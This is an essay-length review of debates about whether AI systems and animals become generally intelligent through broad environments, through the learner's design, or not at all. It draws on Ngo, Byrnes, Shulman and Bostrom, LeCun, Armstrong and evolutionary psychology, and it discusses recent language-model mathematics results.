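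Godfrey-Smith defines complexity as variety, meaning having many different states. Seth explains that the thesis makes a complex environment necessary for cognition but not sufficient. Cognition is useful only if something that matters to the organism varies and the organism can observe cues that reliably vary with it. For example, an animal benefits from checking a berry's colour before eating it if some berries are poisonous and colour reliably distinguishes them. Checking is wasted effort if every berry is safe or if colour is unrelated to toxicity. A world can therefore be too uniform or too random to favour cognition.

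The variety an organism can detect also matters. Seth uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the cues an organism can respond to. An insect that responds to only a few smells would have a narrow world, even in a forest that a botanist would find rich. This supports the premise about sensors, and it means that an agent placed in a rich world does not necessarily have a rich world to learn from.

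Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, turned the thesis into a mathematical model. They imagine a jellyfish that swims briskly all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy. A mutant has touch sensors and flees only when it detects something. With the notation simplified, the mutant does better when:

$$\gamma R - M > \kappa y$$

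$R$ is the share of predator-free occasions on which the mutant correctly stays put, and $M$ is the share of predators it misses. $y$ is how well its sensors discriminate, and $\kappa$ is what the mutant loses for each unit of discrimination. $\gamma$ measures the complexity of the environment by comparing what the animal loses by fleeing needlessly with what it loses by missing predators, after allowing for how often predators appear. When $\gamma$ is near 1, both errors matter about equally, and when it is near 0, avoiding predators is nearly all that matters.

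A jellyfish with a sensor of $y = 1$ and no bias towards fleeing or staying has an $R$ of 0.691 and an $M$ of 0.309. At $\gamma = 1$, the left side is about 0.38, so sensing is worthwhile unless the sensor's cost is higher than that. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the left side is about −0.03, so sensing would not be worthwhile even if the sensor had no cost. If the jellyfish had the same sensor but fled at weaker touches, $R$ might be 0.309 and $M$ 0.067, and the left side at $\gamma = 0.4$ would be about 0.06. Complexity therefore makes more kinds of sensing worthwhile, as the thesis predicts, but sensing can also evolve in a fairly regular world if the animal has the right bias.

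This is some way from general intelligence. The jellyfish has one decision to make, and Turner and colleagues define cognition so broadly that a sponge responding to water currents has it. Their result helps explain why animals use information at all, but not why any animal would become able to do algebra.

A complex world also doesn't always call for complex machinery. Seth recalls Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, which crosses a beach by turning right when there is a clump of sand on its left and left when there is one on its right. The rule is trivial, but the ant's path looks intricate because the beach is. Bacteria raise a similar difficulty. According to Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, microbiologists accept that bacteria with more signalling proteins in their genomes live in more complex surroundings, which fits the thesis, but the number of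 proteins does not always reliably indicate how complex their behaviour is.

In 2017, Godfrey-Smith still valued the thesis but thought he had been wrong to place it on one side of a divide between theories that explain an organism by its surroundings and theories that explain it from within. One can therefore accept that complex environments favour cognition and still explain much of it by the learner's own make-up.

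### Why many tasks may not be enough

In 2020 Ngo asked which environments would lead a learner to become generally intelligent. His answer uses a common picture of how neural networks learn, in which every possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a landscape and the height of the ground is the network's error. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill. How good an environment is for producing AGI then depends on how much lower the generally intelligent settings lie than all the others, and on whether the slopes lead towards them.

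According to the *easy paths hypothesis*, in many environments general intelligence does far better than narrow skills, and training can reach it smoothly. According to the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks, and in most environments training would get stuck at a local optimum where the network has only narrow skills. Ngo assumes training methods much like current ones and learners with few built-in assumptions. A perfect training method would not get stuck at local optima.

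The invented training figures above show how a learner could get stuck. With ten sub-domains, the shared structure takes less training in total than ten tricks. But each trick improves performance after 20 units of training, whereas the shared structure may be of no use until all 60 units are complete. A method that always takes the next small improvement will therefore learn ten tricks. Alice was in the same position when she memorised her routes in fifty towns, because on any given day one more route helped her more than the beginnings of a map.

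Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Programs have played chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft well without general intelligence, although researchers once thought chess would require it. Each time, training on the game produced a program useful only for that game. But these games are narrow worlds, so their history supports the need for breadth just as well as it supports hard paths.

Ngo extends the worry to broad worlds with a different argument. Training always scores a model on particular tasks, and developers have no principled way to reward it for solving them in ways that generalise to unseen tasks. They can add tasks, but they can't come close to covering every kind that a general intelligence should handle. They can also use regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ngo expects this to help, but doubts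 anyone knows whether it can produce generalisation as broad as humans'.

Hard paths is therefore a stronger claim than the need for breadth. Generality could need breadth and still arise from any sufficiently varied collection of tasks. If hard paths is true, most such collections will fail, and success depends on particular features of the environment. Ngo mentions competition among many agents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as candidates.

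### Whether human evolution shows that the path is easy

One objection is that evolution produced general intelligence in an environment nobody designed for that purpose, so perhaps many environments would produce it. Ngo replies that this ignores an observation selection effect. Only creatures with general intelligence ask the question, so they will always find that their ancestors' environment was good enough, however rare such environments are.

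Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, analyse this effect. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed.

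God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

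The self-indication assumption very strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. As Ngo points out, the mere fact that humans evolved favours neither that view nor its opposite under the self-sampling assumption alone.

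Other species may be better evidence. Ngo imagines giving every animal species a brain with as many neurons as a human's, with no added weight or energy use, then letting only their brains evolve for about a hundred million years while their bodies stay the same. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Ngo expects that most would not. Many animals are too solitary to benefit much from communication, and many cannot handle complex tools. Others might soon become so good at exploiting other animals that further intelligence would help them little.

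Nobody can run the experiment that would test this guess, but Shulman and Bostrom offer some evidence. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, not that anything like it evolved elsewhere. Yet octopuses have memory and use tools, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate branches. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving a crow's abilities from a primitive nervous system was therefore probably not extraordinarily hard.

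Timing also gives a clue about the later stages. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among those who succeed, a lock that would normally take 100 hours takes about as long as one that would normally take one hour, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. Similarly, if our evolution included several very improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. So very likely at most one of them occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

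All this counts against the most extreme versions of hard paths, but a crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. These animals also all evolved on the same planet from an ancestor that already had neurons, so they may have shared the same luck. Ngo makes a similar point about his own thought experiment. If sexual selection turned out to be essential, for example, many animals would have it, but an AI's training environment would lack it unless somebody added it.

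Ngo lists features that may have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and sharp senses. If all of these were needed together, developers will find it hard to design a suitable environment. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment is probably not the one most like nature. Much of natural selection was for traits such as immune defences, whereas engineers could build an environment that selects directly for abstract reasoning.

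Ngo agrees that designers have some advantages. For instance, an AI trained on a great deal of human language does not have to invent language. He is less hopeful about other features. In 2020 even the best video games came nowhere near simulating the flexible handling of objects, and learning to do science in a general way might take thousands or millions of example theories. He is very uncertain how common easy paths are, but he asks anyone who believes they have found a set of tasks that strongly favours general intelligence how their position differs from that of earlier researchers who expected the same of their own tasks.

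## The view that generality lies in the learner, and that text can be world enough

Ngo's doubts about environments rest on his assumption that future networks will have little built into them, so what they become will depend mostly on what they practise. Anyone who rejects this assumption can instead attribute general intelligence to how a mind learns. Some ways of learning may be far more general than others, and a mind with the right one might master almost any field even after growing up in a narrow world. A related claim is that text can easily supply the world a learner needs, because people have written about nearly everything.

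### Judging a mind by what it can learn

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* recommends assessing generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. It compares humans with the peregrine falcon, which can dive at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which can dive miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Arbital adds that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

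A mouse and a child may grow up in the same house. Both learn where the food is, but only the child later learns to read the labels. This suggests that the difference lies in the learner, though not conclusively, because the child also has hands, and parents who talk to it in a language the mouse can't use. But even a mouse with hands and attentive parents probably wouldn't learn to read.

The supplement acknowledges that nobody knows what the human brain has that a mouse's lacks. It suggests that some kinds of learning produce parts that can be reused. For example, Beth, who studied a map of her town, can also plan a route around rush-hour traffic and would have a head start in designing another town's streets, while Alice's memorised routes don't help with either task.

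Proponents of this view accept that human learning isn't perfectly general. People can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs do. Arbital also points out that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, though calculus is objectively much easier.

This account keeps the constitutive reading of "need", since finding out how much a mind can learn still means trying it on many domains. It challenges the developmental reading, but the human example is weaker support for that challenge than it seems. Although our ancestors never did algebra, they tracked animals, made tools, raised children and argued with their neighbours. Our ability to learn algebra shows that a mind can go far beyond the domains that shaped it, but not that a narrow set of domains could have shaped such a mind.

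One possible reply is that a good learner could be designed instead of evolved. A commenter on Ngo's 2020 post accepted that enough evolution or reinforcement learning in the right environment would produce AGI, but thought this would be a fairly brute-force search through possible designs, and that people who understood what they were doing could build much more efficient agents. If so, a broad world might be necessary for finding a general learner by blind search but not for designing one.

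Developers already design parts of their learners. For example, DeepMind's engineers programmed AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, to look ahead through possible moves using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), the researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that a generic network could have discovered an efficient version of this method in training. He guesses, with little confidence, that the network's version might be a million times less efficient.

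### Text as a record of the world

A universal learner still has to learn from something. *building agi using language models*, a LessWrong post, contrasts language modelling with chess and Go because language encodes information about "the entire world, not just the world of the Goban" (the Go board).

The way pretraining scores a model makes this more concrete. If the model gives probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, its penalty in bits is:

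$$\text{penalty} = -\log_2 p$$

Suppose a passage contains "17 × 24 =" followed by 408. A model that can't do arithmetic might give each of the ten digits an equal chance, for a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or about 10 bits for the whole answer. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. Similarly, a model predicts a recipe better if it has learned that butter melts, and the last chapter of a detective story better if it can infer who committed the crime. A model can therefore learn something from every subject people write about, without anyone having to build a separate environment for each.

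Memorising is also a poor strategy when there is enough text. According to another commenter on Ngo's post, GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model, was trained for less than one full pass through its training text. A memorised answer helps only if the same passage comes up again. Learning to multiply is more useful because it also helps with multiplication problems that weren't in the training text.

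But text covers some subjects more than others. Suppose that multiplications like this one appear once in every million words and that the model's average penalty is 5 bits a word. Learning to multiply would then reduce the total penalty by 10 bits in every 5 million, or 0.0002%. These figures are invented, but they show how a subject can appear in the text and still hardly influence training.

An AI that learns from text also doesn't have to invent language, which a comment by Byrnes on Ngo's post suggests may be hard. He called the evolution of language a chicken-and-egg problem, because speakers gain nothing by putting rich ideas into sounds unless listeners are already trying to extract them, and there is no use in listening for such ideas until speakers express them. He suspected that such problems explain why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve.

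The people who wrote that text had eyes, hands and appetites. A model that learns from it may not need a body, but its world still depends on what those people experienced through theirs. Minai's objection that this is only "book learning" is therefore correct about where the knowledge comes from. Whether that matters depends on how much people write down of what they learn through their bodies.

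The leaders of DeepMind, the London laboratory behind AlphaGo, had taken the opposite view. Ngo, who worked there as a research engineer until about 2020, later recalled on Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold that they "really believed that you needed grounded, embodied data in order to be intelligent". He said the laboratory did very little work on language, and most of that work used language to steer agents in simulators. Some of its researchers hoped to go beyond AlphaGo by having agents play against one another in more complex environments.

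Ngo connected this bet with the founders' background in neuroscience, which can also lead to a learner-centred view. Hsu had the impression, which he warned might be unfair, that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis sees today's scaled-up language models as an interim phase. On this view, the final system would learn more as humans do, without needing all the data our species has ever produced.

### The argument over GPT-3

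In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes GPT-3 as more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. He recalls that many people had expected such an increase in size to bring diminishing returns, but it did not. Ngo published *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) soon after GPT-3's release, and the discussion below it turned to what GPT-3 had shown.

Byrnes thought that GPT-3 fell short of AGI because of its architecture (its internal design) rather than its environment, though he allowed that some video "couldn't hurt". He asked whether Ngo agreed that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, learn more than older types from the same data. If so, some future type might learn more still. Ngo agreed about transformers but replied that the content of what they learn comes from the environment. Nobody had built knowledge of grammar into GPT-3 by, say,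 giving it a different transformer for each part of speech. Ngo thought that the more general such networks become, the more their training determines whether they turn into an AGI.

Byrnes then caricatured both positions, assuming in each that a transformer trained to predict text can't reason. On his own view, researchers would eventually invent a better architecture, train it on the same text, and get AGI. On Ngo's view, GPT-3's success without reasoning was a sign that predicting text doesn't require reasoning, so a new architecture trained on text would not reason either. Ngo and Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, both accepted the caricature, although Shah would not rule out that a bigger transformer might reason.

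Ngo compared GPT-3 with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which had also mastered tasks without general intelligence, though he thought GPT-3 was significantly weaker evidence. But a network that predicts text fairly well without reasoning shows only that reasoning is unnecessary for predicting text that well. Reasoning may still be necessary for predicting it better. For example, a model that guesses the digits of a product such as 408 can predict nearly everything else on the page correctly and still reduce its prediction loss by 10 bits by learning to multiply.

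The commenter who mentioned GPT-3's unread text also objected, more practically, that a lack of environments was not what held researchers back. Nobody had failed to master Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules. Agents that did badly at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* did not need more Atari games, and OpenAI's Universe, a huge collection of games and other computer tasks, had not failed for lack of tasks. Ngo answered that better environments might still help more than the unsolved ones researchers already had. He asked whether anyone would know what to train on if the field had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computing power. But he conceded that environments were a less plausible bottleneck in 2020 than they would be in later decades.

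A similar dispute has continued over environments for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will push AI progress above its existing trend. But that claim is about the speed of progress, which could stay on trend because developers keep improving their environments.

At the end of the exchange, Shah wrote that GPT-3 had shown "quite a lot of generality", so he now thought it more likely that designing a suitable environment would not be too hard. Ngo agreed, and called GPT-3 "an update towards the environment not mattering as much as I thought".

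If a large amount of internet text is enough to produce a fairly general model, then suitable environments are easy to find, as Shah said. It doesn't follow that the environment matters little, because the text was enormously varied. GPT-3 is good evidence against at least the stronger forms of the hard paths hypothesis, but it is hardly evidence about what a narrow world can produce, since it wasn't trained in one.

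### What Byrnes thought a transformer would lack

Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* grew out of the same discussion and describes more specifically than the supplement what a general learner might do. A program can recognise handwritten digits by going straight from the image to an answer. It can also contain ten *generative models*, each able to produce images of a different digit, and find the one that best accounts for the image. Byrnes thought that human brains work in the second way, with a vast society of such models.

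Generative models can be combined with one another. Someone who can picture purple things and jars can picture a purple jar without having seen one, but "stationary dancing" fails because its two parts make contradictory predictions. A reader can assemble an unfamiliar physics concept from ones they already have, with few examples or none. The search for a model that fits can also continue for as long as necessary, as when someone stares at a picture for a minute before spotting the camouflaged animal.

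If this is how people cope with new domains, the learner-centred view has a mechanism, since a learner can combine old parts into wholes that were never in training. But Byrnes remarks that people need years to build up a "healthy and diverse" society of models before they can learn so quickly. Breadth therefore still matters, unless a narrow world could supply enough of these parts.

Byrnes thought a transformer could imitate this process only within limits. It would need far more examples to form a lasting new concept, and its number of layers (96 in GPT-3) would cap how long it could deliberate. It could respond flexibly to its current input, but only a couple of steps beyond the concepts people commonly use. He made these claims with "very low confidence", and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume he still agreed with them. They are useful anyway because they are specific enough to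 compare with what happened.

### What language-based systems have done since

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and so almost certainly beyond any fast algorithm. It implies similar limits for a family of other problems. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

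In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that checking a few places reveals whether the whole is sound. The proof uses neither of the two existing standard codes, the long code and the short code.

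This looks like more than a couple of steps from familiar concepts. If the model is a transformer, as leading language models have generally been since GPT-3, that part of Byrnes's prediction was wrong. A model can also avoid the cap on deliberation by writing out its working and reading it back, so that the network runs again for each new word. A 96-layer network that writes 10,000 words of working does 960,000 layers of processing in sequence. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The proof doesn't test Byrnes's other worry, about lasting concepts, because a model can invent a code during one attempt without keeping it for the next.

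The proof was one of many results, which cover most broad areas of mathematics, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly 9% of them. Of those results, 63% are full solutions. The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

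The profile of abilities is still uneven. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI, whereas most mathematicians who could prove such a theorem could also explain it. When generality is measured as evenness, an agent that succeeds at the harder task but fails at the easier one loses points, however impressive the success.

### What the achievements leave open

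A system without a body has now done mathematics that the best human specialists could not, so grounded, embodied data is not necessary for this kind of work. This is strong evidence against the belief Ngo remembers from DeepMind, at least for mathematics.

The result does not show that text alone was enough, because developers now also train their leading models on images and on many interactive tasks in which the model acts and receives a reward. The *‘RL scaling’ directory* on Gwern's website lists a 2025 report on start-ups that build replicas of Amazon and Gmail so that AI agents can practise using the internet. OpenAI's announcement gives the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems, but does not describe the training data. So both sides of the 2020 argument can claim the result, Byrnes because models now deliberate at length and Ngo because training now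 rewards good reasoning. In 2020 Ngo had suggested improving GPT-3's environment by annotating its text to mark good reasoning.

Concluding that breadth is unnecessary would be a bigger mistake, because these models learned from one of the most varied collections of material ever assembled. That material included mathematics, a field in which the models have practised extensively, so proving a new theorem is in-domain generalisation, even when the methods surprise experts.

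To separate the learner's contribution from the world's, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed. Suppose they take an older and a newer type of network, train one copy of each on a narrow collection and another on a broad collection of the same size, then count how many examples each copy needs to master a field that neither collection covers. This would measure how efficiently an agent picks up a skill, which is the basis of Chollet's definition of intelligence. The table gives invented results for three possibilities.

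| What matters | Older network, narrow training | Older network, broad training | Newer network, narrow training | Newer network, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the learner | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90 |
| Mostly breadth | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 90 |

The last column is the same in every row, and today's leading models all fall in that column. Byrnes's observation that transformers learn more than older networks from the same text counts against the second row, but it doesn't distinguish the first row from the third. Testing that would require training a modern network in a narrow world and then measuring how quickly it learns something else.

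Such an experiment is hard to set up. The two collections should be equally difficult, because under Gwern's version of the scaling hypothesis, networks generalise more as problems get harder, however varied the problems are. The new field would also have to use symbols that both networks know. Otherwise, a network that had studied only mathematics would fail a test on contract law simply because it couldn't read the contract. An unfamiliar card game written in mathematical notation might meet this requirement.

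Another approach is to remove one field, such as mathematics, from a broad collection of training text and measure how quickly the model learns it afterwards. This would come closer to the human case, since people can learn algebra even though their distant ancestors had none. But numbers turn up in recipes, bus timetables and football reports, so the deletion would never be complete. And if the model did learn quickly, that would show only that a broadly trained model can go beyond its training, which people who think breadth is essential already expect.

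## The view that every intelligence is specialised

Both explanations of generality, that it comes from the world or that it comes from the learner, presuppose that people have it. Yann LeCun denies that they do. "Human intelligence is not generalized at all," he said in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, adding that people only consider problems they can imagine. If he is right, people have no general intelligence for a broad world to explain.

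### No free lunch

Part of the case is mathematical. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), according to which no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster sees two days and must predict the third. One forecaster always predicts no change from the second day, and another always predicts a change. A third learns from the first two days, predicting no change if they were alike and another change if they differed. There are eight possible three-day records, and each forecaster is right about exactly four. No method could do better, because each pair of opening days is followed by sun in one record and by rain in another.

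Counting all eight records equally means assuming that the past doesn't help predict the future. Now suppose that on the coast each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before, while in the mountains it has an 80% chance of being different.

| Forecaster | All eight records | Coast | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Always predicts a change | 50% | 20% | 80% |
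| Learns from the first two days | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The learner does worse than the local specialist in both places because two days of observation are sometimes misleading. If it watched for a month first, it would almost always recognise the pattern and be right about 80% of the time in both. So the theorems rule out a learner that is best in every conceivable world, but not one that does well throughout a broad world with regularities. They do imply that a learner's success depends on its assumptions, and this one assumes that the pattern it has seen will continue.

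In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong calls the theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most. Relaxing the requirement to most environments is not quite enough, since most possible long weather records have no pattern either. A general learner needs the environments it actually meets to have regularities it can find.

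### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult, so chess can't be very hard in itself. Walking seems easy to people but is hard for machines, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. They explain both with the evolutionary argument mentioned earlier, and add that people learn new things well only within the range they evolved for.

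LeCun also used chess in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that people "suck" at the game because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. It also quotes Demis Hassabis's reply on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

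LeCun and his co-authors answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither general argument settles much. Being able to run any program is not enough for general intelligence. Deep Blue's hardware could in principle have run a checkers program, but Deep Blue could not have learned checkers. The tiny sliver is weak evidence on the other side. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that nothing with limited computing power can predict what a randomly chosen Turing machine will do, so failing at such problems does not show a limit specific to humans.

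Chess is a better example, because machines play it well and people, by LeCun's standard, play it badly. But people wrote the chess programs. Whether this makes people general depends on whether the tools they build count towards their intelligence. Armstrong thinks humans with computers come closer to general intelligence than humans alone.

### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones fail. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every computable environment, and an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because human abilities are not general. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, would need an ever-growing set of tests.

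They propose aiming for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which could learn to surpass people at anything people do, as well as learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and would use separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which was trained specifically to predict protein structures and did so far better than earlier systems. They also cite large models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

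The energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, which is false when the tasks share structure. The paper acknowledges this but notes that competing tasks can cause negative transfer. How much a generalist loses depends on how the tasks are related, which the no-free-lunch theorems cannot determine. A model that sends queries to internal specialists is still one agent that handles many domains, so on the constitutive reading it can be general.

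The proposal is also closer to AGI than its name suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues say it most resembles Chollet's definition, and their main objections are that he calls it general and uses humans as the benchmark. They don't specify what makes a task useful, so the breadth of their goal is undecided.

Their argument against relying on language models is weaker. They say that when a model predicts one token at a time, its errors grow exponentially with length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no error is ever corrected, a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being flawless. But models can check and correct their work. With the proof assistant Lean, they can catch errors even in a proof as long as one of the generalised Riemann hypothesis might be.

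### Joining specialists, or building them

Generalists might be possible but much weaker than specialists. Armstrong imagines scoring an agent's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplying the scores to get its power. Multiplication favours all-rounders, because one very low score greatly lowers the product. But suppose that agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the narrowest agent is the most powerful for the same effort.

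Armstrong considers the reply that a developer could network specialists together. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, they would make (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. He doubts that combining them is so easy, and supposes that the result might be only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than that of either specialist alone. A comment under the post illustrates the difficulty with an expedition like Columbus's. Somebody has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and an expert in only one of these cannot weigh it against the others.

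Another commenter thought this was a problem only in practice, because in principle every prediction problem means predicting a string of ones and zeros. The reply was that people don't learn social skills that way. Language models, however, learn in roughly that way. They learn both chemistry and etiquette by predicting the next token, so one network can relate the two without a specially built interface. Joining different kinds of knowledge that text can express now looks much easier than it did in 2014.

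A generalist might also build the specialists it needs. Armstrong worried that a general ability to program would already require general understanding. But Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. Someone else suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence may be one that acquires skills, and that it works only when a person can translate a new field into ways of thinking they already have.

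Like Ngo, Armstrong pointed to programs that had mastered games without general intelligence, and he concluded that people should lower their estimates of how feasible general intelligence was. By the same reasoning, people should raise their estimates now that language models can discuss chemistry, write programs and prove theorems.

### Whether there is a faculty behind the skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017, *The evolution of general intelligence*). One appealing explanation is that a single faculty, intelligence itself, produces all the successes.

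In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers don't need this faculty. They treat generality as multitask learning and define it as a model's expected score over a distribution of tasks. A model that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three equally common tasks has a generality of 0.6. They add a version of the measure of spread described earlier to supplement this average.

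On this view, tasks that make overlapping demands can produce correlated scores without a common faculty. Suppose each test draws equally on ten independent skills, and two tests share four of them. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.4, although no single skill is needed for every test. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make the related argument that general intelligence in animals is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait.

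This shows that the correlations can be explained without a separate faculty, but it doesn't rule one out. Dhar and colleagues try to go further with a story about engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind them and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. But the first engineer's robot succeeds by learning a representation that transfers across all three sports, which is hard to distinguish from what the second engineer was looking for.

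They also claim that using $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating a model's average performance by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Their own derivation doesn't support this. With $m$ examples per task, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they derive the bound on the left but then replace it with the one on the right:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

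For 25 tasks with 100 examples each, the left side is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the right side is 0.02. More examples of the same 25 tasks cannot remove the 0.2, which comes from having so few tasks. More tasks help, but only in predicting performance on further tasks from the same distribution, so results on a thousand board games would be poor evidence about performance at cooking.

### Specialised minds in evolution

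Evolutionary psychologists have had a similar dispute about the human mind. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that natural selection favours specialised mechanisms because a general one handles each problem less well than a mechanism specialised for it. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A single alarm would be less useful, because a monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard but look up or dive into the bushes when an eagle comes.

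They go on to argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved at all, for three reasons:

- **No common standard of error.** Avoiding relatives is right when choosing a mate and wrong when someone needs help, so a learner cannot carry one rule about relatives from one domain to the other.
- **Lessons that no lifetime can teach.** Selection favours helping a relative when the cost is less than the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness. For a full sibling, that means paying a cost of 2 for a benefit of 5 but not for a benefit of 3. Nobody can observe the effects on later generations in time to learn this.
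- **Too many possibilities.** With ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion plans to consider, and a mind with no built-in sense of relevance would have to examine them all.

These are good reasons to expect some built-in guidance, but they don't show that people lack general ability. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the rule about relatives mathematically in 1964, so a human mind could discover by reasoning what it could not have learned from experience. Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can improvise. In a later chapter, *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which solves new ones. A desert ant that walks straight home after a winding search for food has the dedicated kind. They suggest that evolution may have produced the improvisational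 kind as a network of specialists like Armstrong's, by bundling many dedicated programs and adding machinery to regulate how information passes between them.

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, argues that the evolutionary arguments give no reason to prefer a mind made of specialised mechanisms to his "Library Model", in which general mechanisms draw on innate knowledge about particular domains. Burkart and colleagues also think guidance can take simpler forms than a complete specialised mechanism. For instance, a young animal that follows its mother will learn what is worth attending to.

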